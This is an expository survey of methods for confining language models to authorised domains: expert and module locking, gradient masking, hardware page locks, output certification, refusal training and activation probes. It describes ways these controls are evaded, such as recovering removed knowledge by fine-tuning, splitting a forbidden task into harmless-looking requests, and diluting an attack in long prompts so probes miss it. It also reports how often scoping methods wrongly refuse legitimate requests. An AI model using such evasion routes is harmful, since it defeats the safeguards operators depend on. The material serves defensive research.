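If ordinary training already put each subject in its own experts, a developer would only have to find the chemistry ones. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this separation in six released models. The study examined neurons, the individual units inside each expert, using text that included mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each domain, it selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to the output.

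Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random selection would give about 6%. Domains therefore rely on partly different neurons, but these overlap considerably.

Zhou and colleagues then checked which experts contained the neurons they had selected for only one domain. On average, 13–23% of all experts had an unusually large share of a domain's exclusive neurons, and together they held 66–83% of those neurons. Locking these experts would leave between a sixth and a third of the domain's exclusive neurons working. It would also damage the model's performance in other subjects, because the same experts serve several domains. Toxicology is only a small part of medicine and chemistry, so there is even less reason to expect it to have its own experts than these very broad domains.

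*EMO* (2026) describes a way to make experts specialise more. The router first picks a pool of experts for the whole document, and every token has to use that pool, rather than the router choosing freely for each token. Since a document usually stays on one subject, groups of experts come to specialise without anyone labelling the text. This makes the groups more usable on their own, but nobody chooses which group learns which subject. A regulator could lock toxicology separately only if it happened to end up in a group of its own.

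### Steering knowledge as the model learns

Another approach is to decide in advance where the model will store a subject. During training, a model predicts the next token, and an algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to improve the prediction. A document about viruses normally changes weights throughout the model. In the simplest form of the idea, the training software multiplies each change by a mask:

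change in θ = −η × m × ∂L/∂θ.

Here θ is a weight, η sets the size of the step, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the text. The mask m is 1 if this document may change this weight and 0 if it may not.

In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the general method, which masks gradients as they flow back through the network. They trained a model with 700 million parameters, directed what it learned from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "viruses" and "vaccine", into 80 units in each of eight layers, and then deleted those units.

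The deletion initially raised the loss on both virology text (by 1.7) and ordinary web text (by 1.9). The model was then trained briefly on web text to repair it, and on two documents to try to restore the virology. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text. This suggests that the virology was harder to restore, though the remaining gap was small.

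The gap was nearly as large when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 chosen tokens out of the measurement, so the deleted units had stored knowledge beyond those words. The researchers call this effect absorption. Once some units have learned about viruses, they help predict related text that nobody labelled, which leaves the rest of the model less to learn from that text. Absorption matters because no one can label every relevant passage in a training set of trillions of tokens.

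Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). It reserves some weights for the restricted subject and treats text according to its label.

| Label | Weights that help to predict the text | Weights that the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | All | Reserved weights only |
| Permitted | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
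| None | All | All |

The permitted text teaches the model to manage without the reserved weights, so deleting them later does less damage.

They used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (which combine information from different tokens) and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. After they deleted the reserved part, it took 350 steps of further training, or about 92 million tokens of biology, to bring the model's biology back to its normal level. A model originally trained without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also took 350 steps.

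By contrast, 50 steps were enough to undo RMU, a well-known unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal representation of a subject. Masking made training about 5% less efficient, which seems a small loss for this much resistance. But the model was far too small for a meaningful test of dangerous skills, so Shilov and colleagues could measure only how well it predicted text.

A separate experiment measured leakage using stories in English and Spanish. The software treated 144 million tokens of Spanish as unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% as many. The leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that trend continued in larger models, incomplete labels would be less of a problem for this method than for filtering,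 but frontier models are far larger than 64 million parameters.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each restricted subject a physically separate module. Their method, GRAM, adds one small module per subject to each layer, next to a larger core that always runs:

h = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + m_N E_N(x).

E₁ is the core, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The operator, not a learned router, chooses which modules a user may have. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering the data would require a separate model for each combination.

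The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on text from a restricted subject always changed that subject's module, and about half the time it also changed the core. Changing the core helps the model learn the subject but lets some of that knowledge into the core.

Roland and colleagues measure the capability that remains by how much ordinary training would produce equally good predictions. A score of 1 matches a normal model at the end of training, and 0.5 matches it halfway through. When half the training text had no labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects whose modules were off, while filtering out only the labelled text gave 0.85. GRAM was clearly better at removal, but a model that predicts virology text as well as a normal model does 60% of the way through training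 retains much of the capability.

Much of that score probably reflects general language ability, which helps with text on any subject. Consistent with this, the gap between permitted and removed subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The recovery tests used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover more. They also don't know how GRAM would be affected by post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

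### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Gradient masking and GRAM require training a model from scratch, which is expensive. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, which moves hazardous knowledge within an already trained mixture-of-experts model.

1. The developer adds eight experts to every layer. These start as copies of the original experts that hazardous text uses much more often than general text does.
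2. The developer weakens the originals of those copies by scaling down their weights.
3. Training continues on both kinds of text. Among the experts, hazardous text can change only the new ones and general text only the old ones. A mask of −∞ hides the new experts from general text.
4. Two penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.
5. The developer removes the new experts and uses a light dose of RMU to suppress the knowledge left behind. Putting the new experts back then gives a full version for authorised users.

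The hazardous knowledge in the old experts fades during this process because the training no longer reinforces it.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three models. The table gives the biology results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%, and MMLU tests general academic knowledge.

| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
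| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Full version, with the new experts | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| Delivered version, without the new experts | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| New experts removed, without RMU | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU applied to the original, without new experts | 41.6% | 81.8% |

Removing the new experts from the full version lowers the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and the MMLU score by 2.9. A lock would switch between these two versions, so this is the relevant comparison for a lock. Both scores fall further over the whole procedure. Between the original model and the delivered one, WMDP-Bio drops from 83.2% to 32.4% and MMLU from 82.4% to 77.2%.

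Qwen3.5 on biology was also the most favourable of six settings. In the least favourable, cybersecurity on Gemma 4, removing the new experts lowered the score by only 9.5 points.

RMU caused much of the drop in the score. Without it, removing the experts left the score at 62.9%, so a model with only those experts locked would still have answered most of the questions. But RMU hides knowledge more than it removes it, and further training can bring the knowledge back. Jin and colleagues tested this with 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science material removed.

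| What they fine-tuned | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after |
|---|---|---|
| A model treated with RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| The delivered version | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| The full version, removing the new experts afterwards | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% result, which applies to a developer who still has the new experts. Most of the biology that returns during fine-tuning goes into those experts and disappears when the developer removes them. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have them, so the 63.0% is a better guide to what that person could achieve. An attacker would also presumably fine-tune on biology text, which should work faster. The separation is therefore much more useful if the model stays on machines where users can't retrain it.

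### Moving the lock into hardware

In all these experiments, software applied the mask or deleted the weights. None tested a hardware restriction, in which the experts would be stored on separately protected pages of memory and the chip would revoke access to those pages. The parts seem compatible, and the sequence might go as follows.

1. The serving program loads the restricted experts onto pages that contain nothing else.
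2. Firmware that the serving program can't alter makes those pages unreadable unless it receives a valid authorisation.
3. The routing code masks the same experts, so that permitted work never needs them.
4. If someone deletes the mask and the router picks a locked expert, the chip raises a fault and the computation stops.

The software mask would still be necessary. After REX moved the biology in one model, Intern-S2, into new experts, the router still gave those experts about 20% of the routing weight on ordinary text. A chip with locked pages and no mask would therefore keep stopping on harmless requests.

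The weights to be locked also can't share a page with other weights. Each private expert in Huang and Singh's model takes up about 9.4 megabytes, or between four and five 2-megabyte pages. The loader would have to leave part of the last page empty so that locking one expert doesn't also lock part of the next one, but this wastes little memory. Selective gradient masking is harder to fit to pages, because its reserved units are slices of larger tables. In a common layout, one of those tables would store the reserved units as 128-byte strips 8 kilobytes apart, so every page would contain both reserved and ordinary weights. The developer would have to rearrange the tables before locking them.

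Page permissions are harder to use when serving many users together. A software mask can give each request in a batch its own permissions, but page permissions apply to a whole program, and the chip reads an expert once for all the requests that need it. An operator could run separate programs for authorised and unauthorised users, or change the permissions between batches. Either would make batches smaller and waste some of the chip's capacity. The operator would also have to keep the two groups' key-value caches separate, since locking an expert doesn't erase the results it has already produced.

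A developer may be able to get most of the benefit more easily by using attested key release for each module separately. A machine without the virology key then couldn't read the virology module, even if someone had tampered with its page tables. This would control access by machine instead of by request, which is less flexible, but it needs no new circuits. It would work best with GRAM or REX, whose modules a developer can store as separate files.

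### Knowledge that belongs to several subjects

Even a perfect lock would protect only what the locked weights contain, and subjects overlap. In REX's biology tests, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but 57–75% of the loss in score. On Intern-S2, the delivered model answered 68.2% of the questions in those ten subjects correctly, compared with 85.8% for a version treated only with RMU. The two scored within a percentage point of each other on all other subjects.

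How much this matters depends on the authorised domain. A tax firm can do without virology and most of medicine, so it loses almost nothing. A hospital would lose knowledge it needs, and a vaccine laboratory might find the model useless. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a forbidden capability overlaps heavily with a desired one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

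A tax assistant raises a different problem, because a rule that permits only tax would have to lock nearly everything else, while the experiments lock only a few named subjects. In the closest test, Roland and colleagues divided children's stories by topic and increased the number of locked topics from 4 to 20. The separation weakened a little but held. However, children's stories are much simpler than the whole of human knowledge, and the core of a real model would still contain a great deal of chemistry from general web text.

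The model may also be able to do without the locked weights. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) show in *FlexOlmo* how much this varies by subject. They started with a public model of 7 billion parameters. For each of seven private text collections, they trained a new expert alongside a frozen copy of the public model, then combined all the experts under one router. To withdraw a collection, the operator deletes its expert and the matching row of the router. This removes the collection completely, because no other part of the model trained on it.

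Removing training data doesn't necessarily remove the skill it teaches. Shi and colleagues removed news articles from the public model's training data, but the model still scored 76.0 on a test of writing news. The combined model scored 80.7, so locking the news expert could take away very little. In mathematics, the public model scored 8.2 and the combined model scored 48.5, so a lock could take away much more.

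Nobody has measured where making a nerve agent falls between these two. It probably requires some specialised facts, which a developer could try to confine to one module, and a lot of general skill in reading, calculating and planning, which every useful model needs. Cloud and colleagues note that a model might learn enough from general biology to help with a biological weapon, even if its training data contained nothing about weapons. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to a user who supplies the missing facts in the prompt. Locked weights therefore protect facts best when they are hard to find and hard to work out, especially if access rules also stop the model from looking them up.

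Someone also has to decide which text counts as part of the subject. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's automatic topic labels, while Roland and colleagues mostly sorted documents by the archive they came from and its categories. Neither set of labels was designed to identify text about nerve agents, and errors in the labels would carry over to any lock built on them.

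## Defining an authorised domain and testing text against it

Any restriction by subject, including a lock on part of the weights, requires someone to separate permitted text from forbidden text. A developer can do this with a list of examples, a probability distribution over texts, or a written statement of the model's purpose.

### Examples, probabilities and purposes

To define a domain by example, a developer collects some requests that the model should answer and others that it should refuse, then trains a classifier, or the model itself, to tell them apart. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a study led by IBM Research, takes this approach. Its formal definition classes every possible request as relevant or irrelevant, and requires the model to answer the relevant ones well and refuse the rest. In practice, a developer has a few thousand examples,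 and the classifier or model has to generalise from them to all other requests.

A probability distribution can define a domain without a list of every permitted text, because it gives any text a score. For example, a language model trained only on tax documents assigns a fairly high probability to a sentence about deductible expenses and an extremely low one to a sentence about laboratory glassware. The developer picks a threshold and treats anything below it as outside the domain. But the score measures how closely a text resembles the training documents, so an unusual tax question may score lower than a familiar-sounding sentence that has nothing to do with the user's taxes.

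A stated purpose might be "help customers complete their tax returns". A person or another language model judges whether each request serves it. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a test of whether models stay on topic, includes instructions for such a judge. The judge receives a description of the domain's scope, tasks and exclusions, and classifies each question as answerable within the domain, outside it but related, or unrelated.

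In a post on the forum LessWrong, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues argue that an organisation's AI service should by default refuse any request outside the organisation's purpose. They borrow this rule from computer security, and point out that people don't agree on a complete list of unacceptable uses. Refusing by default avoids the need for such a list, but the written purpose must then cover everything legitimate users need.

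### Four hard cases

All three definitions can separate tax law from poetry, but they give different results for requests near the boundary. The table shows the likely results for four such requests, assuming each system works roughly as intended.

| Request | List of examples | Probability distribution | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse asks a medical assistant to do arithmetic | Refuses if arithmetic is among the irrelevant examples | Accepts a dose with units, but is unreliable on bare numbers | Accepts if the calculation is for a patient |
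| A pupil asks a chemistry tutor about a toxic reaction | Depends on the most similar examples | Probably accepts, since textbooks describe such reactions | Accepts a safety explanation but not production instructions |
| A customer asks a service bot for code that fixes their order | Refuses if code is among the irrelevant examples | Refuses, since service transcripts rarely contain code | Accepts |
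| A user divides a forbidden task into permitted requests | Accepts each one | Accepts each one | Accepts each one, unless the judge considers them together |

In the arithmetic case, a nurse may need the dose for an 18-kilogram child at 15 milligrams per kilogram, and a pupil may want to multiply 18 by 15 for homework. Both need the number 270. It is sensible for a medical assistant to allow all arithmetic, because refusing to multiply would make it useless to the nurse and helping with homework does almost no harm.

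In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) build this kind of tolerance into their definition by dividing texts into the target domain, a forbidden set and a harmless remainder that the system need not guard against. To decide whether an off-topic text should be forbidden, they suggest asking whether an adversary would want it and whether it could hurt anyone. No adversary would want "The sky is blue" repeated three times, and it could not hurt anyone, so it can be ignored, while a recipe for tax fraud belongs in the forbidden set. A love poem is harmless, but an operator might still forbid poems if there were enough requests for them to strain its computers.

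The chemistry case shows that a text can be on topic and still dangerous. A pupil should learn that mixing bleach with an acid releases chlorine, but someone who wants to release chlorine could use the same sentence. Emde and colleagues mention a supermarket's meal planner whose suggested recipe would create chlorine gas. The planner was supposed to produce recipes, so a check on subject matter alone might well have passed this one. The tutor therefore needs a rule about harm as well as one about subject.

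In the customer-service case, suppose a customer's script orders ten items instead of one. Only a definition based on the stated purpose leads to the helpful answer, but it is also the easiest to abuse, because a user can describe any programming job as a fix for an order. The judge could guard against this by checking whether the order exists and whether the code relates to it, but it would need access to company records as well as the text.

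### A task divided into permitted requests

The divided task is the most serious of the four cases. Suppose someone wants to use a tax assistant to plan a fraud based on fake invoices. They ask five questions that honest business owners also ask: how another country taxes consulting firms, how to register one there, what a consulting invoice must include, what records a business needs to support the fee, and how long it must keep them.

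Yunis and colleagues define scoping as a function that takes one request and returns an answer or a refusal. Such a function can't refuse a group of requests while accepting each request in it. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of permitted requests, and a fraudster asks five questions that look just like ordinary ones, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, the same as for an honest customer who asks five questions.

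Judging the whole conversation as one request would help, since a judge that reads all five questions might detect their combined purpose. The user could get around this by starting a new conversation for each question, opening several accounts or asking a different company's model. An operator could link a person's requests over time, but this would mean keeping the kind of record that confidential computing is meant to prevent.

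Even a complete record might not be enough, because the user can put the pieces together without the model. The chip then never performs a computation about fraud, so no detector on it could find one. The same problem arises when an agent divides a job among several copies of a model and gives each copy only its own part, although the operator can at least monitor that agent.

### Domain certification

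Most filters offer only test results as evidence that they work, and a new attack can make those results obsolete. Emde and colleagues wanted a mathematical limit that would hold for every possible prompt. They define it in two steps. In their notation, L(y|x) is the probability that model L produces the text y in response to the prompt x, and 𝕊 is the set of all token sequences. A model has an atomic certificate ε_y for a particular text y if

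L(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every x in 𝕊.

No prompt, however cleverly an attacker writes it, can then make the model produce that text with a probability above ε_y. A model has a domain certificate ε if the same limit holds for every text in the forbidden set 𝔽:

L(y|x) ≤ ε for every x in 𝕊 and every y in 𝔽.

Nobody can list all the forbidden texts, so in practice Emde and colleagues calculate the domain certificate for a finite sample of them.

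The method for obtaining certificates is called VALID. It needs a second, much smaller language model, the guide G, trained only on text from the authorised domain. The operator also chooses a threshold, k, and a maximum number of attempts, T.

1. The main model, L, writes a complete answer, y, to the prompt.
2. The guide calculates G(y), the probability that it would have written the same answer. It doesn't receive the prompt.
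3. VALID compares the two probabilities. If log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) is at most k × N_y, where N_y is the number of tokens in the answer, the user receives the answer.
4. Otherwise, VALID discards the answer and the main model tries again.
5. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

The threshold grows with the length of the answer because the gap between the two models' probabilities also grows with each token. If M is the combined system, then for every prompt x,

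M(y|x) ≤ 2^(k·N_y) · T · G(y).

VALID accepts y only when L(y|x) is at most 2^(k·N_y) · G(y), so the chance of drawing and accepting y in any one attempt can't exceed that amount. Over T attempts, the chance is at most T times that amount. This limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so an attacker can't raise it by changing the prompt.

### A worked example

Emde and colleagues illustrate the method with a main model that gives every token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is in the domain and 0.01 if it isn't. The table applies these figures to two ten-token answers, with k = 2 and one attempt.

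| Quantity | In-domain answer | Out-of-domain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's probability | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Guide's probability | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Log ratio per token | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Decision at k = 2 | Accept | Reject |
| Upper bound, 2²⁰ × guide's probability | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

VALID always rejects the out-of-domain answer to this prompt. To get that answer accepted, an attacker would have to find a prompt that lowered the main model's probability of writing it to about 10⁻¹⁴ or less, whereas attackers normally try to make a forbidden answer more likely.

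The limit of 10⁻¹⁴ applies to one exact wording. If ten different tokens would do equally well at each position, there would be ten billion versions of the answer, and their limits would add up to about one in 10,000. This is still a useful guarantee, but a much weaker one. The domain certificate has the same weakness, because it gives the limit for the worst text in the sample, not for the sample as a whole.

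### How well VALID worked

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical test, the main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The guide had 184 million parameters and was trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. The forbidden texts were answers to questions on other subjects, such as geography.

With the threshold set to reject 10% of permitted answers, 95% of the forbidden texts in every test had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. On the medical task, a looser threshold separated permitted from forbidden answers best, rejecting 1% of the permitted ones and 99% of the forbidden ones.

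Stricter certificates require rejecting more permitted answers. In the medical domain, a certificate of 10⁻⁵ required rejecting 15% of them. Emde and colleagues also used PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, and counted a question as correct only if the main model got it right and VALID accepted the reference answer. The score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

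The paper gives an example of how strict a certificate might need to be. An operator that receives ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year, would need to limit the probability of a given forbidden response to roughly 10⁻⁹ per request to expect that response no more than once a year. A limit of 10⁻⁵ would allow about 3,000 a year. These worst-case figures assume that every request is a successful attack, but a busy service would probably still have to give up a good deal of its usefulness to get the guarantee.

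The results also depend on how the developer sampled the domain. A guide trained on medical literature should assign a very low probability to a paragraph of geography. It would probably assign a higher probability to a paragraph on toxicology, because medical papers discuss poisons, so the limit for that paragraph would be weaker. A certificate calculated from geography answers therefore gives little assurance about toxicology.

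Because the guide doesn't receive the prompt, it can also approve an answer that makes sense only in another context. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that tells a user to file a report "once a year". The same words would pass if the user had asked how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answers.

For scope restriction, the more important limit is that the certificate covers only the text that leaves the system, not the activations that produced it. VALID examines an answer after the main model has finished writing it, so by the time it rejects a forbidden answer, the chip has already done the forbidden work, perhaps T times. A model could also reason about a forbidden subject and then write an ordinary sentence about tax, which VALID would correctly accept.

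### Training a model to refuse irrelevant requests

A simpler approach is to train the main model to refuse irrelevant requests. Yunis and colleagues tested this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Granite and Llama 3.1). They drew requests from a large public collection of language tasks and usually trained on 2,048 relevant and 2,048 irrelevant examples. They measured how often each model refused relevant requests, irrelevant requests of types used in training, and irrelevant requests of new types.

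They compared six methods:

- **System prompt:** an instruction to answer only certain kinds of request.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training on correct answers to relevant requests and "I cannot answer that" for the others.
- **Preference learning:** training on pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other.
- **Circuit breakers:** training that pushes the model's activations on irrelevant requests away from their original direction, so that the model produces gibberish.
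- **Fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers.**
- **Probe:** a small classifier that reads the activations and decides whether the model should answer.

The table shows the results for Mistral in two experiments. The relevant requests involved classifying and writing text in one experiment, and mathematics and carrying out simple programs in the other. A good method has low figures in the "relevant" columns and high figures in the "new irrelevant" columns.

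| Method | Text tasks: relevant refused | Text tasks: new irrelevant refused | Maths and programs: relevant refused | Maths and programs: new irrelevant refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference learning | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
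| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

Every method except the system prompt refused at least 95% of irrelevant requests of familiar types. The methods differed mostly on new types. Fine-tuning hardly ever refused a relevant request and gave some of the best answers, but it let through about half or more of the irrelevant requests of new types. The probe caught over 90% of these, but it also refused almost one in five relevant text requests. These figures are averages over several kinds of task, and results varied widely between tasks.

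The variety of irrelevant examples strongly affected which method worked better. In tests where the relevant task was judging a text's sentiment, Yunis and colleagues increased the number of irrelevant task types while keeping the total number of examples the same. Circuit breakers did better than fine-tuning when there were few types, and fine-tuning did much better when there were more. A likely reason is that with few types, fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse those particular tasks instead of everything outside the domain. This is a weakness of defining a domain by example, since the irrelevant examples for a tax assistant, for instance, have to represent every subject other than tax.

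In an extended version of the paper, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) also tested a narrower domain, which allowed summaries of news articles but not of other texts. Most methods could learn this distinction if the training data included summaries of other texts as examples to refuse. Without those examples, circuit breakers and the probe usually still did well, but fine-tuning alone did not. A developer who wants a precise boundary should therefore collect examples from just outside it.

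The extended version includes attacks such as placing a permitted exchange before the irrelevant request, or adding a false instruction that changes the permitted task. Circuit breakers and the probe resisted these attacks better than the other methods did, but the researchers concluded that "none of these methods are even close to perfect". The models tested were small by current standards. Refusal improved with size among Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may do better, but attackers will also have better tools.

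Delcourt and colleagues got similar results in smaller experiments on two Llama 3.2 models. Prompting was unreliable, while simple classifiers of the models' activations separated science and engineering questions from others with over 90% accuracy. For models that handle images as well as text, *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that adjusting activations as the model runs balances missed and mistaken refusals better than earlier methods. A stricter setting will still generally refuse legitimate users more often.

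### Making a model bad at everything else

A model that refuses to do something may still be able to do it. *Position* (2026), a paper on unlearning, gives the example of a model that became better at mathematics by training on another company's reasoning without permission. If its developer later trains it to refuse those particular problems, it will appear to have unlearned them, and a test of its output would not reveal that it has kept the improved reasoning.

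Non-transferable learning aims to remove a model's ability outside an authorised domain. Wang, Xu and colleagues introduced the method in *Non-Transferable Learning* (2021), published at a conference in 2022. They observed that encrypting a model can control who uses it but not what data they use it on. They called their alternative "applicability authorization".

Ordinary training reduces a model's errors. Non-transferable learning does this for the authorised domain while increasing them elsewhere. It minimises

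L_ntl = L_S − min(β, α · L_A · L_dis).

L_S is the error on the authorised domain and L_A is the error on another domain. L_dis measures how differently the network represents the two domains internally. The minus sign means that training favours a network that does badly on the other domain and keeps its representations of the two domains separate. The constant α sets the strength of this effect, and β caps it so that it doesn't outweigh the main task.

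Wang and colleagues tested the method on pictures. An ordinary network trained to read digits on varied backgrounds also read plain handwritten digits with 97.0% accuracy. After non-transferable learning, its accuracy on the plain digits was 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while its accuracy on the authorised pictures fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%. They also developed a version for developers who don't know the forbidden domain in advance. It trains the network to fail on altered copies of the authorised pictures. This usually worked nearly as well, although in one case the network still read 39.2% of the unauthorised digits.

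However, "domain" has a narrower meaning here. Both sets of pictures showed the same ten digits in different visual styles, so the network learned to do a single task, and only on pictures in the permitted style. Restricting a language model to tax law is a different problem, because text on forbidden subjects shares its words, grammar and much of its reasoning with text on tax law.

Researchers have since extended the method. *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification* (2022) applied it to sorting texts into categories and added a secret key that restores the blocked ability. *SOPHON* (2024) presents a method meant to keep a model bad at a forbidden task even after someone fine-tunes it on that task. But *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) tabulates 11 methods, only one of which was for text.

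Hong and colleagues also tested five of the image methods on nine sets of pictures. All five worked reasonably well on simple pictures but struggled with complex ones. On one difficult set, ordinary training gave 45.6% accuracy in the authorised domain, while the original non-transferable method, which is supposed to preserve that accuracy, gave 7.6%.

The restrictions were also easy to remove. On a simpler set of pictures, the five methods kept accuracy in the forbidden domain between 10% and 25%. A specialised fine-tuning attack raised it to between 44% and 64%, compared with 66% for an ordinary network. The attacker needed only a tenth of the training data, all from the authorised domain. When attackers used labelled data from the forbidden domain instead, accuracy under SOPHON, the method designed to resist such attacks, rose from 25% to 73%.

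Non-transferable learning therefore isn't ready to confine a language model to a subject. Like REX, it might hold up better on attested machines where users can't retrain the model.

### What hardware could add

Preventing retraining is one of several ways that hardware could support these methods. It could also make sure that a filter runs on every request. If a filter runs on a share r of requests and catches a share d of the forbidden ones it examines, then it stops

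r × d

of all forbidden requests, provided that whether it runs doesn't depend on the request. Suppose the filter catches 91%, as the probe did in the text experiment. If a dishonest operator switched it off half the time, it would stop about 46%. Attested software or a guarantee processor could raise r to 1, and the filter would then stop 91%. The remaining 9% would still get through, and the filter would go on refusing 19% of relevant requests, because those errors come from how it classifies text. Hardware can protect that judgement from interference but can't make it more accurate.

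To enforce VALID, the hardware would have to attest the main model and the code that chooses its tokens, as well as the medical guide. VALID compares the guide's probability for an answer with the main model's, so an attacker who made the serving program report lower probabilities for the main model could get any answer accepted. The proof also assumes that the program samples answers according to the main model's probabilities. At 16 bits per parameter, the guide would need fairly little protected memory, about 370 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the main model.

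The system would also have to hold back each answer until VALID had checked all of it. A 500-token answer generated at 50 tokens a second would take ten seconds to appear, and longer if VALID rejected the first attempt. Checking the answer in pieces would shorten the wait, but the user could then receive the start of an answer that VALID would have rejected as a whole.

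## Detecting the domain from activations and hardware counters

VALID checks the text of an answer, so it can only run once the answer is finished. A probe reads the activations that produce the text, so it can flag a request while the model is still processing the prompt, and it might even respond to a subject that never appears in the output. Google and Anthropic already use probes to catch dangerous requests. Other researchers have designed much simpler monitors as circuits, mainly to detect damaged models.

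### A weighted sum and a threshold

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of d activations, x₁ to x_d. A linear probe multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

The probe raises an alarm if the score s is above a threshold. Suppose a probe reads three activations with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, a constant of −1 and a threshold of 0. Activations of 1.5, 0.2 and 0.4 give a score of 2.0, which raises an alarm. Activations of 0.3, 1.0 and 0.4 give −1.2, which doesn't.

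To find the probe's weights, a developer runs the model on labelled texts, some about chemistry and some not, and records the activations. The developer then trains the probe to give the chemistry texts high scores and the others low scores, without changing the model. To set the threshold, the developer usually chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 1%, and finds the score that only that share of permitted prompts exceeds. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more forbidden requests.

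Probes add little computation because they use activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that reads all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

### What a probe would cost in circuitry

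The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 8,192 activations per token in each of its 80 layers. A probe on one layer would need 8,192 multiplications per token, and 16 kilobytes of memory for its weights at 16 bits each. If the chip served 128 users at 50 tokens a second each, the probe would need about 52 million multiplications a second. A single multiplier running at one gigahertz could do this in about 5% of its time.

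A probe on all 80 layers would need 1.3 megabytes and about five such multipliers. Prefill would require more multipliers, because the chip processes prompts much faster than it generates answers. The probe would still add only about one multiplication for every 100,000 the model performs.

Finding the activations would be harder for a probe circuit than multiplying them. The chip does not label any block of numbers as the output of a particular layer. The serving software determines where each layer's output is stored, may combine several steps so that the output never reaches main memory, and may spread the layers over several chips. The circuit would need that software to supply the location of the activations, and altered software could supply the location of harmless numbers instead.

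The circuit's weights would also have to be replaceable, since each model needs its own probe. For both reasons, the circuit would still depend on attestation. The serving program could already run the probe as attested software, which would give much of the same protection without a new chip.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main experiments used prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Harmful requests in this domain are hard to detect because they closely resemble legitimate ones, such as a student asking how a famous breach worked or a programmer asking for a review of vulnerable code.

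The probes were trained on short prompts, but Gemini also accepts prompts of about a million tokens. To test the probes on long prompts, the researchers placed harmful requests before, after or between large collections of program code. A linear probe that averaged its score over every token missed 99.1% of the attacks.

Suppose each token in a 20-token attack scores 5, and each of 980 tokens of ordinary code scores −1. The average is −0.88, so a probe with a threshold of 0 raises no alarm. If the probe instead averages each run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result, the score is 5.

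The design that Kramár and colleagues selected works this way and also uses attention, a learned rule for how much each token should count. Attention alone wasn't enough, because a million ordinary tokens could still outweigh the attack. The table compares these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
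|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
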